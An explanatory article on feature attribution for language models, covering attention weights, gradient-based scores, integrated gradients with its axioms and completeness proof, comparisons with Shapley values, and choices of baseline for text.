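# Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients and Attention Weights in Language Models

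## What attribution scores measure and how they select inputs

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input influenced that output. In a language model, the parts are usually words or fragments of words. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists some typical uses: tracing an invented claim in a summary back to its source, finding the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful reply, and working out which features of a prompt a model relies on. People also use the scores to select parts of the input, such as words to highlight for a reader or passages to keep when a prompt is too long. Several quite different measurements are called attribution, and their results look alike when displayed.

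### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Nearly all current models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the steps. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers, often between 12 and 96 of them, then updates the vector at every position. A final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. The model draws the next token from those probabilities,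 appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Many tasks fit this form. Stanford course slides (2025) turn sentiment analysis into next-word prediction with prompts such as 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is'. If the sentence were instead "The plot was not dull", the model might predict "positive".

### One attention head

Information moves between positions through attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. A head multiplies the vector at the current position i by a learned matrix to get a query. From every position j up to and including i, it uses two further matrices to compute a key and a value. It then compares the query with each key and mixes the values accordingly:

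score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

αᵢⱼ = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), with m running over all positions up to i

headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

dₖ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the division keeps the scores from growing too large. The αᵢⱼ are the attention weights. If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 1, the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head's output is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer multiplies this output by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector at position i.

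An attention weight is a share in a mixture of value vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.67 on a value vector of length 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.24 on one of length 5. A token also has many attention weights, because each head computes its own. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, has 126 layers with 128 heads each, or 16,128 heads in total (Jurafsky and Martin).

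### What an attribution method computes

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model f and an input X with d features and returns d numbers, one per feature. The model's output must be a single number, called the target. In the running example, the target could be the logit of "positive".

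The user decides what counts as a feature. Single tokens are the simplest choice, but a tokenizer may split "spending" into two pieces that mean little on their own, and changing only the first word of "Palm Coast" produces the name of a city that does not exist. Captum, an open-source library for explaining models, therefore lets users treat words, phrases or whole sentences as one feature with one score.

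Attribution in this sense is narrower than explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat it as splitting one prediction into contributions, and they distinguish it from a causal claim about what would happen if somebody changed a feature in the world. They also argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, since each must define what a feature's absence means or choose what to compare the input with. The results depend heavily on these choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

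### Four questions about one sentence

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate what four kinds of measurement might give for "The plot was not dull", with the logit of "positive" as the target.

| Word | Attention weight in one head | Length of the gradient | Drop in target after removal | Marked by a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.1 | no |
| plot | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no |
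| was | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.2 | no |
| not | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5.0 | yes |
| dull | 0.13 | 2.1 | 2.5 | yes |

The attention weights come from one head at the last position of the prompt. The five words receive 0.30 of the total weight, and the rest of the prompt receives 0.70. This split is plausible because the token that marks the beginning of a text often acts as an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of weight without carrying content. Researchers have debated since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions.

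**What is the output locally sensitive to?** A gradient is the rate at which the target changes when an input number changes slightly. Each word's embedding holds many numbers, so each word has many gradients. Ferrando and colleagues describe two common ways to reduce them to one score. One takes the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative. The other, gradient × input, takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, and its sign can distinguish support from opposition. Both scores describe the effect of tiny changes, but text changes by whole words. In the table, "not" has a small gradient although removing it makes the largest difference. This can happen when the target has levelled off around the actual input, so that a small change has almost no effect but a large one does. This saturation is one reason to use integrated gradients, which averages gradients along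 a path from a reference input to the real one.

Ablation measures how much the output changes when a feature is removed. It runs the model with and without feature i and takes the difference, f(X) − f(X without i). Suppose the logit of "positive" is 6.0 for "The plot was not dull", 1.0 without "not" and 3.5 without "dull". The scores are then 5.0 for "not" and 2.5 for "dull", which add up to 7.5. If the logit is 4.0 with both words removed, the joint drop is only 2.0. The effect of each word depends on the other, and Miglani and colleagues acknowledge that removing features one at a time may not capture such interactions. Removal can also leave broken text, such as "The plot was not", and the model's behaviour on it may tell us little about its behaviour on normal text. Replacing "dull" with "slow" would keep the grammar, but the score would then compare "dull" with "slow" rather than with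 the absence of a word.

Most readers would mark "not dull" and be satisfied with an explanation that did the same. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one.

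An attribution can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because highlighted content words would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not show how the model reached that answer. Mistaking a persuasive explanation for a faithful one could do real harm in court, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending may rely on reasons that played no part in it.

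*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared the words that annotators marked in film reviews with the top-scoring words of a fine-tuned model. Agreement was 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This comparison cannot show whether low agreement means that the scores are wrong, or that they are right and the model uses different words from people.

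Jacovi and Goldberg think perfectly faithful explanations will probably never exist, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. Researchers still have not agreed on how to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

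### When an output becomes an input

A language model makes a new prediction for each token it writes, so there are many predictions to explain rather than the single label a classifier produces. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to follow them, but an attribution meant to show where the meaning came from should identify "black".

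Nguyen's proposal is to state an attribution contract along with any set of scores. It has five parts, with the initials SCOPE: the model **s**core that serves as the target, the **c**onditions that stay fixed, the **o**utput under study, the **p**rocess of generation, and the features **e**ligible to receive credit. Three contracts fit the translation:

| Contract | Output | Stays fixed | Eligible for credit |
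|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | noir | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | noir | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Span-level | Le chien est noir | the whole answer | prompt |

Fixed tokens remain in the input, but the method does not vary or score them. For a whole span, the target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

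Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the error of reading a local map as if it were about the prompt. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary might see most of the attribution on the words just before it and conclude that the source document played no part. The map cannot support that conclusion, because it shows only what helped predict the next token, and the fluent text just before a token nearly always helps.

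To see how much this matters, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to 120 factual questions and the short answers that OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, gave to them. In absolute value, the model's own earlier tokens held 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and only a little over half of the top five tokens were the same. These shares come from one model and answers of at most 16 tokens, and they would probably shift with longer text. The change in ranking seems more important, because it means that deleting the generated tokens from a local map does not repair it.

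A decision inside the model can also be held fixed. In OLMoE, a small router selects a few of the model's many sub-networks to process each token. Integrated-gradients scores are supposed to add up to the total change in the target between the reference input and the real one. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the scores' sum and that change was 47% when the router made new selections at every step and 17% when Nguyen froze them.

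Even the form of the target matters. A token's logit z, its probability p and its log-probability all describe the same prediction, yet the rankings Nguyen obtained from them had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another. The gradients explain why:

∇ log p = ∇z − Σᵤ pᵤ ∇zᵤ

∇p = p ∇ log p

Unlike the logit, the log-probability depends on the token's competitors, because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The factor p in the second line is the same for every input token, so at a single point it cannot change their order. But integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and because p varies between them, it can change the order of the totals.

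Other researchers treat the chain of generated tokens as a technical problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up when a gradient method runs across many generation steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the generated tokens back to the prompt. Better methods of this kind would help, but a user would still have to decide which contract applies.

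### Why this token rather than that one

Predicting a token involves several decisions at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary scores usually give most credit to "from", and reasonably so, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" end that way too. Yin and Neubig therefore replace the target with a difference between the token the model chose and an alternative, the foil:

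target = f(barking) − f(crying)

Any of the earlier methods can then be applied to the new target. The word "dog" stands out when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking". In the sentiment prompt, the plain logit of "positive" combines whether the model answers with a sentiment word at all, which depends on the instruction, and whether it favors "positive" over "negative", which depends on "not dull".

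Yin and Neubig tested the idea by asking ten graduate students to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones. The improvement is statistically significant but small, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it is evidence that the explanations are useful, not that they are faithful.

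Eberle and colleagues found much less difference in classification. For sentiment with two labels, contrastive and ordinary scores selected almost exactly the same words, with an agreement of 0.99. With five medical occupations, both kinds of score still matched human annotations about equally well. The two studies are compatible. When there are two outputs, ∇ log p₁ = (1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂), so the ordinary log-probability already contains the contrast, apart from a scaling factor. The choice of foil can matter far more with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

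### From scores to a selection

The simplest way to use the scores is to rank the features and keep the k highest. Eberle and colleagues needed this step because their annotators had marked words, while their method produced continuous scores. They gave each word the highest score among its tokens, then kept as many of the top-scoring words as the annotators had marked. The result depends partly on whether features are ranked by raw value, which favours those that support the output, or by absolute size, which also brings in those that oppose it.

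For "The plot was not dull" with k = 2, the attention weights and the gradients in the table both select "plot" and "dull", and a reader who saw only those two words would expect a negative review. The removal scores select "not" and "dull". With k = 1 they select only "not", which gives a model little evidence for "positive". The score of 5.0 for "not" measured the effect of deleting it while "dull" was still in place, but top-k selection deletes all the unselected words at once.

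## How integrated gradients assigns credit

In the invented scores for "The plot was not dull", "not" had a lower gradient score than "plot", although removing "not" lowered the target more than removing any other word. Integrated gradients (IG) is meant to avoid this kind of error. It adds up many gradients, so we start with simpler scores that use one gradient or a local average.

### The gradient and two variations

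Let F be the target as a function of the input numbers x₁, …, xₙ. The plain gradient score of input i is

gᵢ(x) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in the embeddings. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a paper on defending language models against planted hidden triggers, scores each token by the length of its gradient vector. This length does not depend directly on how large the embedding is.

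Gradient × input does depend on it, because it multiplies each input number by its gradient:

xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

For a linear model F = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ this gives wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what input i adds to the output. For other models it is an approximation. As Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*, it estimates how the output would change if the input were zero, by extending the slope at x in a straight line:

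F(x) − F(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The estimate is good when the model is nearly linear between 0 and x. Gradient × input also needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample, which is partly why *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses it by default. However, multiplying by the input means that an input of zero always scores zero. If black pixels have the value 0, an attribution map for a picture of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

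That example comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, who were trying to explain why gradient maps of images look so noisy. They found that the gradient of an image classifier could fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ gᵢ(x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

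A σ of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked well, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged these maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or IG. Because they judged by eye, this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG with a one-input network that defeats the gradient:

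f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. If the input is x = 2 and the baseline (the reference input that represents the absence of information) is x = 0, the output rises by 1, and only x could have caused the increase. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient × input are both 0.

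SmoothGrad barely helps. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy samples fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.006. Averaging over a neighbourhood can remove small fluctuations, but it cannot recover a change outside that neighbourhood.

Flat regions are common in real networks. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that an inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero even though its inactivity can carry information, and that sigmoid and tanh functions are nearly flat at high and low inputs. A softmax probability used as the target also hardly changes once the model is almost certain.

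### Gradients along a path

IG measures the slope all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The path is a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), so at each α every input number has completed the same fraction of its change. The integral is the average slope for input i along the path, and the factor in front is the total change in that input. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

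For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline for each token's embedding, one of several options. They applied IG to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" received high scores when the model predicted a numeric answer, as they should. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", the name "charles" counted towards a yes/no answer. A name should have no bearing on the type of answer, so a developer would want to know about this link.

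### Why the scores add up

The scores in the example add up to the change in the output, and this holds generally. The property is called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof takes three steps. First, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), which is the target at the fraction α of the way along the path. Second, the chain rule gives its slope:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Third, we integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the IG scores.

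The third step needs a condition on F. Sundararajan and colleagues asked that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. A known counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two stricter conditions. F must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its rate of change has an upper limit, and it must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. The second condition can fail even for a simple function such as max(x₁, x₂), which has no partial derivatives on the line x₁ = x₂. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along that line.

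The router in OLMoE probably breaks the first condition. When it switches from one sub-network to another, the target can jump, and gradients don't measure that jump. Taking more steps along the path would not close the resulting gap. This explanation fits Nguyen's finding that the gap shrank when the router's selections stayed fixed.

### Computing the integral

For a large model nobody can solve the integral exactly, so programs replace it with a sum over m steps:

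IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

This is a right-endpoint sum, because it takes the gradient at the end of each step. With m = 5 in the one-input example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 50 steps, 24 points lie below 1 and one falls on the kink at x = 1. Software normally sets the slope of ReLU at its kink to 0, so the score is 2 × 24/50 = 0.96.

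The exact scores would add up to 1, so the shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.04 measure the error of the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum every time IG is used and adding steps if the gap is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the exact total, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was so non-linear. Adding steps does not always reduce the error. In the example, 10 steps also give 0.8, while 50 steps give exactly 1 if the gradient is taken at the midpoint of each step instead of the endpoint.

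The completeness check compares only the sum of the scores with the change in the model's output, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel. Suppose a model computes f(x₁) − f(x₂), and both inputs are 2. The exact scores are 1 and −1, but a five-step approximation gives 0.8 and −0.8. The check passes because the scores sum to 0 and the change in output is also 0, even though each score is off by 20%. In a long prompt, where many tokens push the target up and many push it down, a more reliable test is to double the number of steps and see whether the ranking of tokens changes.

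### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They considered testing methods by experiment, for example by altering the top-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the output. But a bad result could come from the method, the model, or the fact that the altered images look unnatural, and they saw no way to tell which.

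| Axiom | Requirement | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score | no | yes |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores | yes | yes |
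| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores | yes | yes |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline | no | yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores | yes | yes |

For IG, completeness implies sensitivity (a). If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, so the one that differs receives the whole change in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that the implication does not hold for attribution methods in general. A method could satisfy completeness and still give the credit to a feature whose value is the same in the input and the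 baseline.

Implementation invariance is the axiom that rules out DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues proposed. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it replaces each gradient inside the network with a ratio of finite differences, and the chain rule does not hold for such ratios. Two small networks from Sundararajan and colleagues show the consequence:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

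g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g always give the same output. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), that output is 1, and IG gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT's rules give 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Whether the scores should differ depends on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know how a network reaches its output may care about the difference between f and g, which IG cannot reveal.

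Because IG is linear, its scores for Yin and Neubig's contrastive target, f(barking) − f(crying), are the scores for "barking" minus the scores for "crying". Likewise, the scores for a whole answer are the sum of the scores for its tokens' log-probabilities, provided that all of them use the same baseline and hold the same tokens fixed. The step from logits to probabilities is not linear, so the scores for probabilities can't be calculated this way from the scores for logits. When Nguyen compared logit, log-probability and probability as targets, any two of them shared only 43% to 60% of the top five prompt tokens.

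### Shapley values satisfy them too

Like IG, the Shapley value from game theory has all six properties. Computing it involves switching the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and recording how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is switched, taken over all possible orders.

For F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG and the Shapley value give different scores. The IG path runs through the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is smaller at every point after the baseline. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are 1 and 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch from their baseline values to their actual values. In either order, the output stays at 0 until both inputs have switched, so the second one to switch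 gets all the credit. Each input is second in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective. IG credits the input that limited the output, while the Shapley value credits both inputs because neither raises the output alone. The difference matters for feature selection, because a feature with an IG score of zero may not be safe to delete. Here x₂ has a score of 0, but setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

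The same function shows that IG scores can be unstable. The scores are 1 and 0 at (1, 1.01), but 0 and 1 at (1.01, 1). They are undefined at (1, 1) because the function has no partial derivatives anywhere on the path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally in all three cases. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that IG can be hypersensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max functions, and that it is stable when the gradient changes smoothly.

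Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the relationship between IG and the Shapley value geometrically. With n features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of an n-dimensional box. IG follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over all routes along the edges. Splitting each feature into many small increments and treating each increment as a separate player makes the Shapley value approach IG for smooth functions.

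Integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value can differ greatly when an input appears many times in a function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example F = x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2. The Shapley value divides the output equally between the inputs, while IG assigns 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents.

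### What the uniqueness theorems prove

The 2017 paper also claimed that IG is in a sense the only method of its kind, but both steps of its argument turned out to have gaps.

Path methods add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, and the credit each input receives can depend on the route. For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), a straight line gives each input 1/2. A route that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the slope for x₁ equals x₂, which is still 0 while x₁ moves. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness.

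They took this result from economics, where IG had existed since 1974 as the Aumann-Shapley method for dividing a joint cost. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the result does not carry over to neural networks. In the economic theorem, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can go down as well as up, so negative scores have to be allowed. Methods whose routes double back then also satisfy all the axioms, and the theorem does not cover them. Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the path methods whose routes never turn back, and weighted averages of them.

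The second step, that symmetry singles out the straight line among path methods, has a gap. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and also in the input. Lerma and Lucas satisfy it with a method that takes the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, though they admit that the method is artificial and see no reason to prefer it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap by also requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. This requirement forces the path to have the same shape for every input and baseline, and together with symmetry it leaves only the straight line.

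This theorem applies only to methods that use a single path that never turns back. The Shapley value averages over many paths, so the theorem excludes it and does not show that IG is better. Sarpong and Commey argue similarly that all the uniqueness results fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

Another theorem by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn is a slight exception, because it assumes no path. It relies on the proportionality axiom, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), IG divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi calculate Shapley scores of 170 and 46, which violate the axiom. Proportionality is natural when investors divide a return on pooled money. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural in machine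 learning, and it is hard to see why the scores for an embedding's coordinates should obey it.

The theorems therefore give a good reason to use a straight line for anyone who has already decided to use a single path. They take the baseline as given, and they do not show that the scores predict how the model would respond to a changed input. Separate impossibility theorems limit the use of the scores for such predictions.

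### From embedding dimensions to tokens

IG gives one score per input number, but a token's embedding may contain thousands of numbers. A reader wants one score per token. If uₜₖ is the score of dimension k of token t, the usual choices are:

sum: Σₖ uₜₖ

absolute sum: |Σₖ uₜₖ|

L1 norm: Σₖ |uₜₖ|

L2 norm: √(Σₖ uₜₖ²)

Some programs average over the dimensions, which ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. For plain gradients, *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) also lists the dot product with the embedding, which is gradient × input summed over the dimensions.

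An invented example with three dimensions shows how much the choice can matter.

| Token | Scores by dimension | Sum | Absolute sum | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, −3.0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| B | 1.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| C | −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

A procedure that keeps only the top token would keep B if it ranked tokens by the sum, C if it used the absolute sum, and A if it used either norm. Only the sum shows that C lowered the target, and only the sum preserves completeness, because the three scores add up to the total change in the output (0.5 + 2.0 − 3.0 = −0.5). The sum is also a dot product between the average gradient and the displacement of the embedding, so it does not depend on which axes describe the embedding space. Rotating the axes would change both norms without changing the token or the model's behaviour.

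The best-known experimental comparison nevertheless favours the L2 norm. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) used two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that a faithful method should give a word and its translation matching scores, so they measured the rank correlation between the scores for English and four other languages. They also deleted the top-scoring words and recorded how far the predicted probability fell.

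| Score | Translation, mean | Translation, L2 norm | Drop after deletion, mean | Drop after deletion, L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| IG | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Activation | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The L2 norm does far better on the translation test, but the choice hardly matters on the deletion test. Zaman and Belinkov trust the translation test more because deletion creates unnatural sentences whose effects may hide the differences between methods.

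The last row of the table casts doubt on this reading. The activation score uses only the values inside one layer, not the target, so it would be the same for any answer we wanted to explain. Yet its L2 norm agrees across translations better than IG's does. A high correlation can apparently arise from properties of the words, such as the typical size of their internal vectors, that may have little to do with the prediction. The norm may be more stable because it discards the signs. The sum is still the only one of the four that can show which words supported an output and which opposed it.

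A similar choice arises when a word consists of several tokens. Adding the token scores preserves completeness, but taking only the highest score, as Eberle and colleagues did, does not.

### What it costs

A forward pass runs the model once, and a backward pass computes the gradients for all input tokens together. The cost of IG therefore depends on the number of steps, while the cost of removing tokens one at a time grows with the number of tokens. For one target and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the counts are:

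| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 50 | 50 |
| IG, 50 steps | 51 | 50 |
| Removing each token in turn | 1,001 | 0 |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | about 100,000 | 0 |

The extra forward pass for IG computes the model's output at the baseline, which is needed for the completeness check. If a backward pass takes one to two times as much compute as a forward pass, IG takes about as much as 100 to 150 forward passes. That is far less than removing every token one at a time from a long prompt, but for a prompt of 20 tokens, removal would take less. The steps of IG are independent, so many can run in parallel, but backward passes need a lot of memory because the program has to store each layer's intermediate results.

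Computing a separate map for each token of a 200-token answer takes 200 × 50 = 10,000 backward passes, while a single map for the whole answer takes 50, because its target is one number. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights, which people who use a commercial model over the internet usually do not have. They have to rely on methods that change the prompt and run the model again.

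## Choosing a baseline and a path for text

Integrated gradients (IG) scores mean little unless we know what the baseline represents. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, which is a valid input and looks empty to people. Text has no such input, because an empty prompt has no positions to match with the words of the real prompt, and any token that fills those positions carries some meaning.

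A language model makes some prediction on any baseline text. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the target is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. But the logit of "positive" need not be zero on any particular text. A contrastive target, such as the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative", has a more natural zero, where the two words are equally likely. Even then, a target near zero doesn't guarantee a suitable baseline. For example, a slightly altered picture of a microscope may score zero for "elephant", but attributions that use it as their baseline may contain traces of the microscope.

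### What could stand for a missing word

The zero vector is the traditional baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is not a valid text input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero-length embedding represents a word with no importance. This argument is weaker for current transformers because most of them rescale the vector at each position to a standard size before each layer uses it. In a Llama model, shrinking an embedding to a tenth of its length barely changes the rescaled input to the first layer.

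The padding token fills out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Attention normally skips it, so the model may have learned little about its embedding. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, note that Qwen models use the same token for padding and for marking the end of a text. A padding baseline for these models is therefore a row of end-of-text markers, which can act as attention sinks.

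BERT and similar models learn to predict words hidden by a mask token from the words around them. If we use the mask token as the baseline for "not" in "The plot was not dull", the model may still treat "not" as likely, and the mask would then have part of the word's effect. The score would measure what the actual word adds to what its context already suggests, not its effect compared with having no word there. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token.

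The last candidate is an ordinary text that should leave the target neutral, such as "The film was very long". This baseline is a valid input, and the scores show how each token contributes to the difference in the target between the two texts. "The" and "was" appear in both, so they always score zero. The neutral text needs as many tokens as the input. A text that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral for the model, so it is worth checking the target's value on the baseline.

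An invented linear model shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 4 for "not" and 3 for "dull", and the target is

F = 2 × x(not) + 3 × x(dull) = 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17

The slopes of a linear model never change, so each score is the slope times the distance from the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline values for "not" and "dull" | Score of "not" | Score of "dull" | Top word |
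|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 and 0 | 8 | 9 | dull |
| Padding token | 2 and 2 | 4 | 3 | not |
| Mask token | −1 and −1 | 10 | 12 | dull |
| Neutral text ("very", "long") | 1 and 2.5 | 6 | 1.5 | not |

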